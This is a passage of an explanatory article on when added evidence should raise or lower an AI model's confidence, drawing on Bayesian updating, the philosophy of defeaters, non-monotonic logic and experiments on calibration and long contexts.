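# When added evidence first supports and then undermines an AI model's answer

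## What it means for added evidence to support and then undermine an answer

A large language model answers a question using information stored in its parameters during training and the text in its context, which includes the prompt and any accompanying documents, search results or earlier conversation. People who rely on the answer often want a number for how confident the model is. Adding one relevant document to the context can raise that number, and adding another can then lower it. The drop may reflect good reasoning or a defect. Philosophers, logicians and statisticians developed standards for such changes of mind long before language models existed, and since about 2025 researchers have run many experiments on how models behave as evidence accumulates.

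Suppose someone wants to know whether a parcel arrived on Monday and, with no evidence, treats yes and no as equally likely. They then find an entry for a Monday delivery in the courier's log. Such an entry is nine times as likely if the parcel arrived on Monday as if it did not, so their belief in a Monday delivery rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The courier firm then announces that software filled in the log automatically, whether or not anyone delivered anything. Their belief returns to 0.5, because the announcement removes the log's support for a Monday delivery without providing evidence that the parcel failed to arrive.

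### The arithmetic of the parcel

The numbers 0.5 and 0.9 are credences, degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for them. First, credences must obey the probability axioms, so a reasoner with a credence of 0.9 that a delivery will come on Monday must have a credence of 0.1 that it won't. Second, when evidence comes in, a reasoner should set the credence of every possibility it excludes to 0, then scale up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1. A reasoner who follows both norms is coherent.

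Striking out and scaling up in this way gives a conditional probability. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E, written P(H | E), is P(H and E) divided by P(E). For example, suppose that 100 of 200 parcels arrived on Monday. Software fills in the log for ten parcels that arrived and ten that did not, and it records all twenty as delivered. Couriers log the other 180 by hand. They never record a delivery that didn't happen, but they forget to record ten that did.

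| Evidence state | Arrived Monday | Did not arrive | Credence in arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Log entry | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Log entry and notice | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Notice alone | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |

An evidence state is the set of evidence in the model's context when someone asks it the question. A reversal occurs when earlier material raises confidence in an answer and material added later lowers it. The step from the second row to the third is a reversal.

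Bayes's rule gives the same results without the crowd, and it is shortest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 0.5 is odds of 1 and 0.9 is odds of 9. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets it out, is:

odds of H given E = odds of H × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. For the log entry it is 90% over 10%, or 9, so odds of 1 become 1 × 9 = 9. The ratio would also be 9 if entries were rarer, say 45% against 5%. It measures the strength of the evidence, but the final credence also depends on the initial one. In the encyclopedia's example, an American picked at random at the start of 2000 had a 0.00873 chance of dying that year. Learning that the person was 75 or older multiplies the odds by about 10, slightly more than the log entry does,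 but raises the probability only to 0.082.

The calculation for the notice has to start from the state that already contains the log entry. Of the 90 entries for parcels that arrived, 10 are automatic, and all 10 entries for parcels that did not arrive are automatic. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/9, and 9 × 1/9 brings the odds back to 1. In an empty context, the same notice has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing (last row of the table). Whether the notice is evidence against a Monday delivery therefore depends on the evidence already in the context. This is one reason to follow the general rule stated in *The Principle of Total Evidence* (Schurz, 2024) that degrees of belief should be conditional on all the evidence one has, not just a favoured part of it.

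Philosophers call information like the notice an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. If a neighbour had watched the door all Monday and seen no courier, their report would be a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion is false.

### Three things called non-monotonic

A monotonic quantity never reverses direction. Writers on reasoning and on language models use "non-monotonic" for three different things, and a conclusion about one is easily misapplied to another.

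In deductive logic, adding premises never removes anything from the set of conclusions that follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls this property Monotony, and everyday inference lacks it. Someone told that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, but withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is also a penguin. Likewise, "the parcel arrived on Monday" is a fair conclusion from the log entry alone, but not once the notice is added. Non-monotonic logics are formal systems for this kind of reasoning.

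Credences are non-monotonic in a second sense, because they can fall as evidence accumulates. The probability axioms allow P(H | E and F) to be lower than P(H | E). This sense is close to the logician's, but a credence can fall without the set of conclusions shrinking. For example, someone who accepts any conclusion with a credence above 0.8 will still accept it after the credence falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Neither lowering a credence nor withdrawing a conclusion is a mistake in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* reports that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm made the point about justification in general, noting that a piece of evidence may make a claim evident while the same evidence plus a further fact does not.

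In the third sense, a model's task accuracy, the share of questions it gets right, falls as the context grows. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between the material a model needed and the question about it. When the input was 30,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the needed material and the question exactly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2%. Padding made only of blank spaces also lowered accuracy.

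This is a fault by definition, because accuracy scores answers against the truth and the padding removed nothing that the model needed. Higher accuracy is always better, whereas a credence should fall if the claim is false. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the result's origins to 1931. Extra material may mislead such an agent on occasion, but by its own probabilities the agent never expects to do worse by looking at it.

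The verdict depends on the right answer staying recoverable, and in some long-context experiments it doesn't. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes that length itself lowers accuracy, at least when a model only has to look something up. Five small open models had to find a four-digit code in a long text. Neutral filler barely hurt four of them, but accuracy dropped to between 0.25 and 0.52 once the text contained at least one statement giving a different code for the same item. Part of this drop was justified, though Liu counts all of it as loss. Nothing in the text marked which code was right, so a coherent reader who saw one rival code should have split belief evenly between the two, halving the probability of the right one. In one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single rival cut that probability to roughly a quarter of its former value on (geometric) average, a larger fall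 than the evidence justified.

Liu's objection does not rule out the effect that Du and colleagues reported. On exam questions, the same Qwen model scored 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with as much blank space, so some padding lowers accuracy even when it contains no competing information. Both papers used models that are small or old by late 2026, and the losses may differ in size in current models.

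### Reading a model's confidence

Credences belong to reasoners, and it is hard to say whether a language model has any. Experimenters avoid this question by using confidence, a number they read from the model for a given answer. They usually get it in one of three ways.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for an answer and the probability that the answer is correct, which is called its stated confidence. A second way uses the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token as it generates text. If the parcel question calls for "yes" or "no", the experimenter compares the probabilities of those two tokens. For a longer answer, a common choice is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. A third way is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the generation, and calculate how often the model gives the same answer. If it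 answers "yes" nine times out of ten, this measure gives 0.9.

These readings can disagree because they measure different things. A token probability is the probability that one piece of text follows another, so it changes when the earlier text changes, even if the change is irrelevant to the question. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and varied only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this shift reversed whether the stated or the token-based reading looked better calibrated. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, so an experimenter who adds evidence should at least keep the instruction constant.

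Stated confidence has a different weakness. The number is generated text, and it is often near the top of the scale. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, collected 15,000 such numbers from five small models, and 13,121 were 90 or higher out of 100. When the same models could skip a question instead of risking a penalty for a wrong answer, they skipped more than a quarter of those high-confidence items. Stated confidence barely correlated with agreement among samples. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of model reliability, stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-based confidence on the same items. Sampling also has limits, because ten samples can yield only eleven different values and the result depends on how much randomness the experimenter allows.

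Whether a reversal appears can depend on how confidence is measured, since confidence that never rose cannot reverse. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o what they called coincidental evidence, such as an explanation that reached the right answer by a guess or a vague memory. Token probability and agreement among samples rose slightly, but stated confidence showed no significant change. A follow-up message exposing the guess could then produce a reversal in token probability and sample agreement but not in stated confidence.

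One way to choose among readings is by their calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. About 80% of answers given with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared the readings on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, verbal hedges such as "probably", and stated numbers. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, worsened the calibration of the first two and improved that of the verbal readings.

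A model can be well calibrated overall while ignoring the evidence. In the parcel example, a model that ignores the log and outputs 0.5 for every parcel is perfectly calibrated overall, since half of them arrived. Ghosh and colleagues found something similar in practice. After calibration, stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement among samples, largely because it stayed close to the average success rate, but it was also about half as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Detecting a model that always outputs 0.5 requires checking calibration separately within each evidence state, where its output would be wrong for every batch of parcels with a log entry.

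### What a single reversal leaves open

Suppose two models both give 0.5 at first, 0.9 after reading the log entry, and 0.5 again after reading the notice. The first model responds to what the notice implies about the log, while the second would have dropped to 0.5 after any sentence in that position, even one about the colour of the courier's van. Both models' numbers for this parcel match those of a perfect reasoner, so the numbers alone can't distinguish them. Calibration can't distinguish them on a single case either, because it is a property of many answers.

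A single reversal can therefore result from either perfect or bad reasoning, and telling which requires more facts. It helps to know the same model's confidence when it sees the notice alone, when the sentence about the van replaces the notice, or when a later message establishes that the software was switched off on Monday. The size of the change also matters. A fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.2 would be in the right direction but too large, because the model would be treating a worthless log as evidence that the parcel was missing.

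## The kinds of defeater and how each should move confidence

How far new material should lower confidence depends on how it affects the existing evidence. It may rebut the conclusion, undercut the evidence for it, reveal that the evidence never existed, or show that the person weighing the evidence is in no state to do so. A coherent reasoner responds differently in each case, but the size of the drop in confidence is often not enough to tell the cases apart.

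### Rebutting and undercutting

The modern account grew out of the philosophy of perception. Roderick Chisholm argued that if something looks red to people, they may presume that it is red until they learn of something abnormal, such as red lighting. John Pollock built this idea into a general theory of reasons and what defeats them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts.

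Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, uses red lighting to show how undercutting differs from rebutting. Someone who learns that an object is under red lamps, which make things of other colours look red, should stop inferring its colour from its look. But they have gained no reason to think it isn't red, since red objects also look red under red lamps. They can just no longer assume that the object wouldn't look red unless it were red. Pollock counts any reason to reject an assumption of this form as an undercutting defeater.

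As an example of a rebutter in the parcel case, suppose that a camera above the door recorded no delivery on Monday. The camera misses some deliveries, but it is eight times as likely to record none if nobody delivered the parcel as if somebody did, and its errors are independent of the log's. The recording alone changes the odds of delivery from 1 to 1/8, a credence of 0.11. Together with the log entry, it gives odds of 9 × 1/8, a credence of 0.53.

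Defeat can also be partial. Suppose an employee of the courier firm vaguely recalls that software handled this parcel, and such a memory is four times as likely if software handled it than if a courier did. Of the 100 parcels with a log entry, software handled 20, half of which arrived, and couriers handled 80, all of which arrived. Given the memory, each software-handled parcel counts four times as much as each courier-handled one, so the weighted counts are 120 arrivals and 40 failures, and the credence that this parcel arrived is 0.75.

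Researchers who model debates as networks of arguments use a third category, undermining, which is an attack on a premise. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) lists it beside rebutting and undercutting. For example, the firm might admit that the entry was for the house next door and that the log has none for this parcel. The credence should then fall below its original 0.5. Couriers usually record their deliveries, so a missing entry is evidence against delivery, and only ten of the 100 parcels without one arrived. If the firm had only withdrawn its report of an entry, without revealing whether one existed, the credence should have returned to 0.5.

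| Added material | Kind | No evidence | Log entry alone | Added material alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software filled in the log | Undercutting | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A vague memory that software filled it in | Partial undercutting | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Camera recorded no delivery | Rebutting | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| The log has no entry after all | Undermining | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

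The software notice and the camera lower confidence to almost the same level, 0.50 and 0.53, and a slightly better camera would make the two identical. Without the log, however, the notice gives 0.50 and the camera gives 0.11. An experimenter who records only the rise and the fall therefore can't tell whether a model took the notice as a reason to ignore the log or as evidence that the parcel never came. The experimenter can find out by asking the question again with the notice in the context and the log left out.

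Pollock at first treated defeat as all or nothing, so a defeater weaker than the argument it attacked had no effect. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, abandoned this view because of lotteries in which one ticket has a much smaller chance than the rest. Suppose ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance and nine other tickets share the remainder equally. It seems reasonable to conclude that ticket 1 will lose. The opposing argument, that each of the other tickets will probably lose and so ticket 1 must win, is weak because each of them has a one-in-nine chance. With thousands of other tickets, each is far more certain to lose, so the opposing argument is stronger and the conclusion about ticket 1 seems less secure. Pollock calls such weak defeaters diminishers. If the argument for a conclusion has strength x and the argument against it has strength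 y, the conclusion keeps a justification of x − y, or none if y is at least as large as x.

This rule has a close counterpart in probability. Starting from a credence of 0.5, the logarithms of the likelihood ratios for the log and the camera subtract in the same way, leaving a small balance in favour of a delivery. The lotteries don't carry over, because ticket 1 has the same one-in-a-million chance of winning in both, so the credence that it will lose is also the same. In Pollock's example, the case for believing something outright weakens, but that shouldn't change a confidence reading.

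### Defeating a defeater

A defeater can itself be defeated. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock imagines someone who has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells them that some swans are not white, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, whom they trust, tells them that Herbert is incompetent. Pollock works backwards from Simon's testimony. Nothing defeats it, so Herbert's argument fails and the original conclusion stands again, which is called reinstatement.

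In the parcel example, suppose the firm sends a second notice explaining that the automatic entries came from another depot and that the first notice had no bearing on this log. The credence should go from 0.50 back to 0.90. If the second notice also establishes that a courier wrote this entry by hand, the credence should rise to 1, because couriers in this example never record a delivery that didn't happen. A reading above its old value is therefore not always a mistake, and the experimenter has to check exactly what the correction establishes.

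The temporary loss of confidence is also reasonable, even when the conclusion was true all along. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a well-known case in which someone sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother then claims that Tom was abroad and that his identical twin was at the library, but she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. A witness who hears her story and doesn't know it is false should become less sure that Tom took the book, even though he did.

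Ties between equally reliable sources are harder to handle. If Smith reports rain and Jones, equally reliable, reports sunshine, Pollock holds that one should believe neither. In *Justification and Defeat*, he calls such tied arguments provisionally defeated, which means they can still block other arguments. This conflicts with probability theory. Suppose one employee recalls that software handled the parcel and a second, equally reliable, recalls that it didn't. On Pollock's rules, the first memory still blocks the inference from the log, so one should suspend judgement about the delivery. On the probabilistic account, the two memories' likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 cancel, and the credence returns to 0.90. The probabilistic answer is better here because only 20 of the 100 log entries were automatic to begin with. Suspending judgement makes more sense if nobody knows how common automatic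 entries are.

### Doubts about the reasoner

Some information casts doubt on the person drawing the conclusion. The survey *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* reserves "first-order evidence" for evidence that bears on whether a claim is true. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, defines a higher-order defeater as a reason to think that one's belief has an unreliable basis. Dutant and Littlejohn, in *Defeaters as Indicators of Ignorance*, describe someone who learns during an important exam that they may have swallowed a drug that impairs reasoning. If a free drug test were available, it would make sense to take the test before submitting the answers. A user's objection to a model's answer may also be a higher-order defeater if the user is likely to have spotted a mistake.

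How far confidence should move is much less clear. Suppose someone reading the courier's log learns that a medicine has been impairing their judgement, and that only seven in ten of their recent conclusions from such logs were right. One answer is to treat their conclusion like the output of an instrument that is right 70% of the time, and move from 0.90 to 0.70. But the medicine had no effect on the courier, the log or the parcel, so the probability of a Monday delivery, given the log entry and the fact about the medicine, is still 0.90. Someone who applied the probability rules without error would stay at 0.90, but this reader has good reason to doubt that they can apply them without error.

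The conflict is clearest with mathematical proofs. A valid proof gives its conclusion a probability of 1, and under the ordinary rule for updating, no later evidence can lower that probability. Yet people should become less confident in their proof when much better mathematicians tell them it has a gap, even if the proof is valid.

Jakob Donskov and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen discuss higher-order defeat as a loss of resilience, according to the University of Leeds' *Jakob Donskov has Publication Accepted in Erkenntnis*. Resilience is how well a credence holds up when more evidence comes in. If a defeater reduces only resilience, the reading could stay at 0.90, and the defeater's effect would appear only in how far the next piece of evidence moved the reading.

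When a higher-order defeater lowers confidence, the confidence readings can look the same as those for an undercutter. A better way to tell the two apart is to ask about an unrelated conclusion, such as one drawn from a train timetable. An undercutter like the notice about the software gives no reason to doubt that conclusion, but a higher-order defeater like a medicine that muddles judgement in general does.

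### What an undercutter does to a probability

Dutant and Littlejohn set out a simple way to define the two main kinds of defeater with probabilities. A rebutter D lowers the credence in H below what evidence E alone gave it, so P(H | E and D) is less than P(H | E). An undercutter also lowers it, but no further than its starting value, so P(H | E and D) is at least P(H). These definitions don't separate the notice from the camera, because both lower the credence and leave it between 0.50 and 0.90, so each would count as both kinds.

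On a better account, an undercutter lowers the degree to which E confirms H, which the likelihood ratio can measure. With the notice already in the context, the log entry's likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1, so the notice undercuts the log. The camera does not undercut it, because with the camera evidence in the context, the entry still multiplies the odds by 9, from 1/8 to 9/8.

The likelihood ratio is a better measure of the support an entry gives than the rise in credence it produces. Suppose the building's porter keeps a separate, equally good log, which also has an entry for the parcel. The courier's entry has a likelihood ratio of 9 whether or not the porter's entry is already there. But it raises the credence by 0.40 when it comes first and by only 0.09 when it comes second, since the credence can't rise above 1. If we measured support by that rise, the porter's log would count as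 undercutting the courier's, which is absurd when the two agree and are independent.

On this account, the line between rebutting and undercutting is not a wall, and material can defeat evidence in ways that fit neither pattern.

| Added material | Kind | No evidence | Log entry alone | Added material alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver gave up and software marked the remaining parcels as delivered | Hybrid | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
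| A tracking page that copies the log | Redundant | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A second support that clashes with the first | Bidirectional | 0.50 | 0.90 | Above 0.50 | Below 0.90 |
| The reader's conclusions are right seven times in ten | Higher-order | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 or 0.90 (disputed) |

A hybrid defeater rebuts and undercuts at once. Suppose the driver abandoned the round, software marked all the remaining parcels as delivered, and only a quarter of them arrived by other means. Learning that this parcel was one of the remaining ones is evidence against delivery, so the credence without the log is 0.25. It also makes the log entry uninformative, so adding the log leaves the credence at 0.25. If the entry had kept its likelihood ratio of 9, the credence would be 0.75, so the undercutting part accounts for the difference.

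Redundant defeat does not lower confidence. The firm's tracking page shows a Monday delivery, but it gets its data from the log. Either source alone supports a credence of 0.90, and so do both together. Once the page is in the context, the log's ratio drops from 9 to 1, as it did after the notice, so the page undercuts the log even though it agrees with it. A model that mistook the page for an independent source would mishandle the defeater by becoming too confident, raising its credence to 0.99.

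The closest philosophical match to an answer that added evidence first supports and then undermines is bidirectional defeat, in which the added evidence supports the conclusion on its own but counts against it when combined with other evidence. Pollock's 2001 paper describes a community in which people tend to confirm one another's statements only when they have made them up. If one person says the president has been assassinated, that is a reason to believe it, but if a second person agrees, there is less reason than before. Each witness is credible when heard alone and neither denies the assassination, so the defeat comes from the combination of their statements. The order in which they speak makes no difference.

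The same can happen with reasons for action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jonathan Dancy's example that giving someone pleasure normally counts in favour of an act, but counts against it if the pleasure is in others' suffering.

This case shows a limit of measuring a model's confidence with only the added material in context. Suppose the second witness's report raises confidence when it appears alone but lowers it when it follows the first witness's report. These effects seem contradictory, so an experimenter might attribute the drop to error. Whether the drop is an error depends on how the two reports are related, and measuring confidence with either report alone can't show that.

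Even all four readings, or any set of probabilities, may not identify the kind of defeater. Suppose two people have a credence of 0.50 that a storm is coming, and a low reading on a household barometer raises it to 0.90. One then learns that the barometer is broken. The other sees a weather station's measurement of the air pressure, which is at a level that storms follow half the time. Both return to 0.50, and both would have been at 0.50 without the barometer. But only the first has learned that the barometer's reading doesn't depend on the weather. The station's measurement makes the barometer irrelevant in a different way, which philosophers call screening off, because the barometer was connected to the storm only through air pressure.

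A defender of the probabilistic account could reply that other questions distinguish the two people, since the first should also ignore the barometer tomorrow, while the second has less reason to. This reply works for the barometer but not in general, because different causal arrangements can produce the same probabilities. Telling the kinds of defeater apart may therefore require knowing what causes what. For this one storm, however, the right credence is 0.50 whichever kind applies.

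### Does an undercutter need help?

On Pollock's account, undercutters and rebutters both work by being reasons to believe something. Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, argues that undercutters can't work alone. In Sturgeon's example, a woman tests some milk and decides that it is fine. She thinks she judged it by taste, but she actually relied on smell. Someone she trusts then tells her that she is having random hallucinations of smell. She now has a reason to doubt that her experience depended on the state of the milk, which is what Pollock's definition of an undercutter requires. But Sturgeon thinks she can reasonably go on believing that the milk is fine, because as far as she knows, she didn't rely on smell. On this view, doubt about a source undercuts a belief only if the person thinks the belief rests on that source.

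People form this extra belief so routinely that they rarely notice it. Sturgeon draws the idea from an unpublished thought experiment by Dorothy Edgington, in which a burglar plans to check a house for an alarm before breaking in. Before looking, the burglar thinks a break-in is likely if there is no alarm and unlikely if there is one. After seeing what seems to be an alarm, the burglar should no longer think the chance of a break-in depends on whether one is really there. The alarm could affect the decision only through what the burglar saw, and the burglar has already looked. Sturgeon infers that people who learn by looking also register that their new belief came from looking.

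Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects both Sturgeon's criticism of Pollock and the account Sturgeon offers instead. One of Casullo's arguments, as McGrath reports it, concerns someone who believes a claim but has equally strong reasons for and against it. Sturgeon thinks that rebutters work unaided, so he has to say that the belief loses its justification even if the person doesn't also believe that the reasons are equally strong. But then it is unclear why an undercutter should need an extra belief when a rebutter doesn't.

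McGrath agrees partly with each side. McGrath keeps Pollock's account for beliefs that people infer from other beliefs. For example, a pollster finds that 87% of a sample of Texans say they will vote Republican, infers that roughly 87% of all Texans will, and then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. The inference is no longer reasonable, even if the pollster has no opinion about the origins of their own belief. For beliefs that come straight from experience, like the one about the milk, McGrath agrees that doubt about the source defeats the belief only if the person also has a belief about what they are relying on, and classifies this as higher-order defeat. This is awkward for Pollock's original example, because if people see that something is red without inferring it, red lighting defeats their belief only with the help of a thought about their own vision.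 McGrath takes this as a sign that fewer perceptual beliefs are immediate than philosophers commonly suppose.

The parcel is a case of inference from a document, so on McGrath's view the notice works as a defeater on its own. Sturgeon's example still matters in practice. If a model already gives 0.90 before it sees the log, its confidence rests on something else, and a notice about the log shouldn't lower it. The table should therefore include the model's confidence with no evidence.

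Demircioglu, in *On the Very Idea of Undercutting Defeat*, examines several attempts to state the conditions for undercutting, finds them all defective and concludes that philosophers lack an adequate notion of it. This criticism does not affect the parcel calculation, because the log's likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1 whether or not the notice is called an undercutting defeater.

### Defeaters as signs of ignorance

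Dutant and Littlejohn want one explanation for all defeaters. They reject the idea that a defeater is whatever reduces the support that evidence gives, partly because it can't account for doubts about the reasoner. Their alternative is that a defeater is evidence that one is not in a position to know the claim. They argue that it is rational to believe something when it is sufficiently probable that one can know it. The camera, the notice and the medicine all make knowledge of a Monday delivery less likely, even though the medicine has no bearing on the parcel.

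The proposal departs furthest from probability when the evidence is purely statistical. The holder of one ticket in a huge lottery can be almost certain of losing, but many philosophers deny that they know it before the draw. Dutant and Littlejohn imagine an investigator, Agnes, who believes she has eyewitness testimony against Agatha and only statistics against Inge. She then discovers that she mixed up the files, and the evidence against Agatha is statistical. The statistics make guilt more probable than the testimony does, so the discovery raises the probability that Agatha is guilty. On their view, it also defeats Agnes's belief that Agatha is guilty, which she should now give up because statistics alone can't give her knowledge.

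Whether this counts against the probabilistic account depends on what a defeater is supposed to defeat. Dutant and Littlejohn are concerned with outright belief, whereas a credence should follow the probability. Agnes should report a higher probability of Agatha's guilt than before but stop claiming to know that Agatha is guilty. A model in her position could consistently give a higher probability of guilt while withdrawing a flat statement that Agatha did it.

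## What non-monotonic logic permits when a conclusion is withdrawn

Someone who reasons without numbers must either hold a conclusion or drop it, as Agnes did with her belief in Agatha's guilt. Since the late 1970s, logicians have built non-monotonic logics for such decisions. Most of these systems replace monotonicity with weaker rules, and a reasoner whose answers break those rules may be making a mistake.

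### Birds, penguins and defaults

Suppose that birds normally fly, that all penguins are birds, and that no penguin flies. Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, represents "normally" with a rule called a default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notation for a default is (γ : θ) / τ, which means that anyone who knows γ and has no evidence that θ is false may infer τ. The default for birds is (bird : flies) / flies.

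Reiter calls a set of conclusions that the facts and defaults jointly support an extension. An extension can't be built directly, so one has to guess the whole set and then check it. The check starts from the facts, adds whatever follows by deduction, and applies each default whose prerequisite γ has been derived, unless the guessed set contains the negation of its justification θ. If this produces exactly the guessed set, the guess is an extension.

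If Tweety is known only to be a bird, a guessed set in which Tweety flies passes the check. Nothing in the set blocks the default, so the check adds "Tweety flies", and deduction adds that Tweety is not a penguin. A guess that leaves open whether Tweety can fly fails, because the default would apply and add that Tweety flies. If we then add the fact that Tweety is a penguin, deduction alone shows that Tweety is a bird and doesn't fly. This blocks the default, so Tweety is flightless in the only extension. The default still applies to other birds.

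Because θ can differ from the conclusion, default logic can also represent undercutting. For the parcel, the default might be (log entry : a courier wrote it) / the parcel arrived. The notice about the software contradicts θ, the assumption that a courier wrote the entry, and so blocks the inference.

Default logic does less well if penguins normally, but not always, fail to fly. The two defaults then conflict for Tweety the penguin and produce two extensions, one in which Tweety flies and one in which Tweety doesn't. Most people would prefer the more specific default, but whoever writes the rules has to add that preference, for instance by making the bird default depend on Tweety not being a penguin.

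Preferential logic gets the same result without this repair. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor write A |∼ B for "if A, normally B". They order possible situations by how normal they are, and A |∼ B holds when B is true in all the most normal situations where A is true. In the most normal situations, Tweety is a flying bird that isn't a penguin. Situations where Tweety is a flightless penguin are less normal, and those where Tweety is a flying penguin are less normal still. Given only "bird", Tweety flies in the most normal situations. Adding "penguin" rules those out, and in the most normal of the remaining situations Tweety can't fly. The added evidence narrows the range of situations without changing their order.

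### Rules that replace monotonicity

Kraus and colleagues proved that a reasoner obeys the system of rules called P exactly when some ordering of this kind generates all the reasoner's conclusions. The table shows how answers could break three rules of P and two stronger rules. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the log entry is in its context throughout.

| Rule | Answers that break it | Verdict |
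|---|---|---|
| Cut | The courier came: yes. The porter has the parcel: unknown, but yes after learning that the courier came. | Disputed |
| Cautious monotony | The courier came: yes. The porter has the parcel: yes, but unknown after learning that the courier came. | Usually a fault |
| Or | The porter has the parcel: yes if Ann drove, yes if Ben drove, unknown if Ann or Ben drove. | A clear fault if only one of them can have driven, otherwise disputed |
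| Negation rationality | The porter has the parcel: yes, but unknown if it rained and unknown if it didn't. | A clear fault |
| Rational monotony | It rained: unknown. The porter has the parcel: yes, but unknown after learning that it rained. | Disputed |

Cut is the rule that if A |∼ B and A ∧ B |∼ C, then A |∼ C. In an example from Kraus and colleagues, someone who expects rain tonight, and expects the horse Fireball to win tomorrow if it rains, should expect Fireball to win. The rule treats an intermediate conclusion as no less secure than the evidence for it. Some would say that every step loses a little certainty, and Dov Gabbay, who had proposed cut as a minimum requirement, later suggested a weaker rule. So it is hard to fault a model just because its answers gradually change to "unknown" along a chain of inferences.

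The rule that bears most directly on reversals is cautious monotony: if A |∼ B and A |∼ C, then (A and B) |∼ C. Someone who expects both rain and a win for Fireball shouldn't give up on Fireball when the rain starts, because they already expected the rain. Together with cut, the rule implies that learning something one already concluded changes none of one's other conclusions. A model can break both rules innocently by answering "yes" whenever a probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

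Reiter's default logic can also violate cautious monotony. In an example adapted from the encyclopedia, one default is that parcels arrive, and another is that if the parcel arrived or the courier left a card, the parcel did not arrive. With no evidence, the reasoner concludes that the parcel arrived, and therefore that it arrived or the courier left a card. The second default can't overturn the first conclusion because it depends on it. But if a neighbour reports that the parcel arrived or the courier left a card, the second default no longer depends on that conclusion, and there is a new extension in which the parcel did not arrive. A reasoner who accepts only what all extensions share must then withdraw the conclusion that the parcel arrived, even though they already believed what the neighbour reported.

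This is weak evidence against the rule, because the two defaults lead to a contradiction under the rules of preferential logic, so a sensible reasoner wouldn't hold both. Aldo Antonelli also showed in 1999 how to redefine extensions so that default logic obeys cut and cautious monotony.

The rule for disjunctive premises, called Or, is that if A |∼ C and B |∼ C, then (A or B) |∼ C. For example, if a party will normally be great when John comes, and also when Cathy comes, then it will normally be great when at least one of them comes. Kraus and colleagues describe how Or fails when the premise A is read as "A is all I know". Suppose a jury's verdict is secret until noon. Someone who knows at eleven that the verdict is guilty can infer a leak, and so can someone who knows that it is not guilty, but someone who knows only that it is one or the other can't. Kraus and colleagues reply that the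 premise is really "I know that the verdict is guilty", and that the rule doesn't apply to alternatives inside "I know".

Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, rejects the rule because of lotteries. Suppose a draw picks one number from 1 to 7. The chance that it is 5, 6 or 7 is three in five if it isn't 1 or 2, and the same if it isn't 3 or 4. But at least one of those conditions always holds, so learning that leaves the chance at three in seven, less than half. The example works because both conditions can be true at once. If A and B exclude each other, the probability of C given "A or B" is a weighted average of its probability given A and its probability given B, so it can't be lower than both. This is why the verdict in the table depends on whether Ann and Ben could both have driven.

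The same averaging supports negation rationality, the rule that if A |∼ C, then C must also follow normally from A together with B, or from A together with not-B. Kraus and colleagues imagine someone who expects a great party, but doesn't expect one if Peter comes, nor if he stays away. Since Peter will do one or the other, this person has no basis for their optimism. An experimenter can easily test the rule by adding a sentence to the context and then replacing it with its negation, as long as the choice of sentence isn't itself a clue.

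### Irrelevant facts and the three composers

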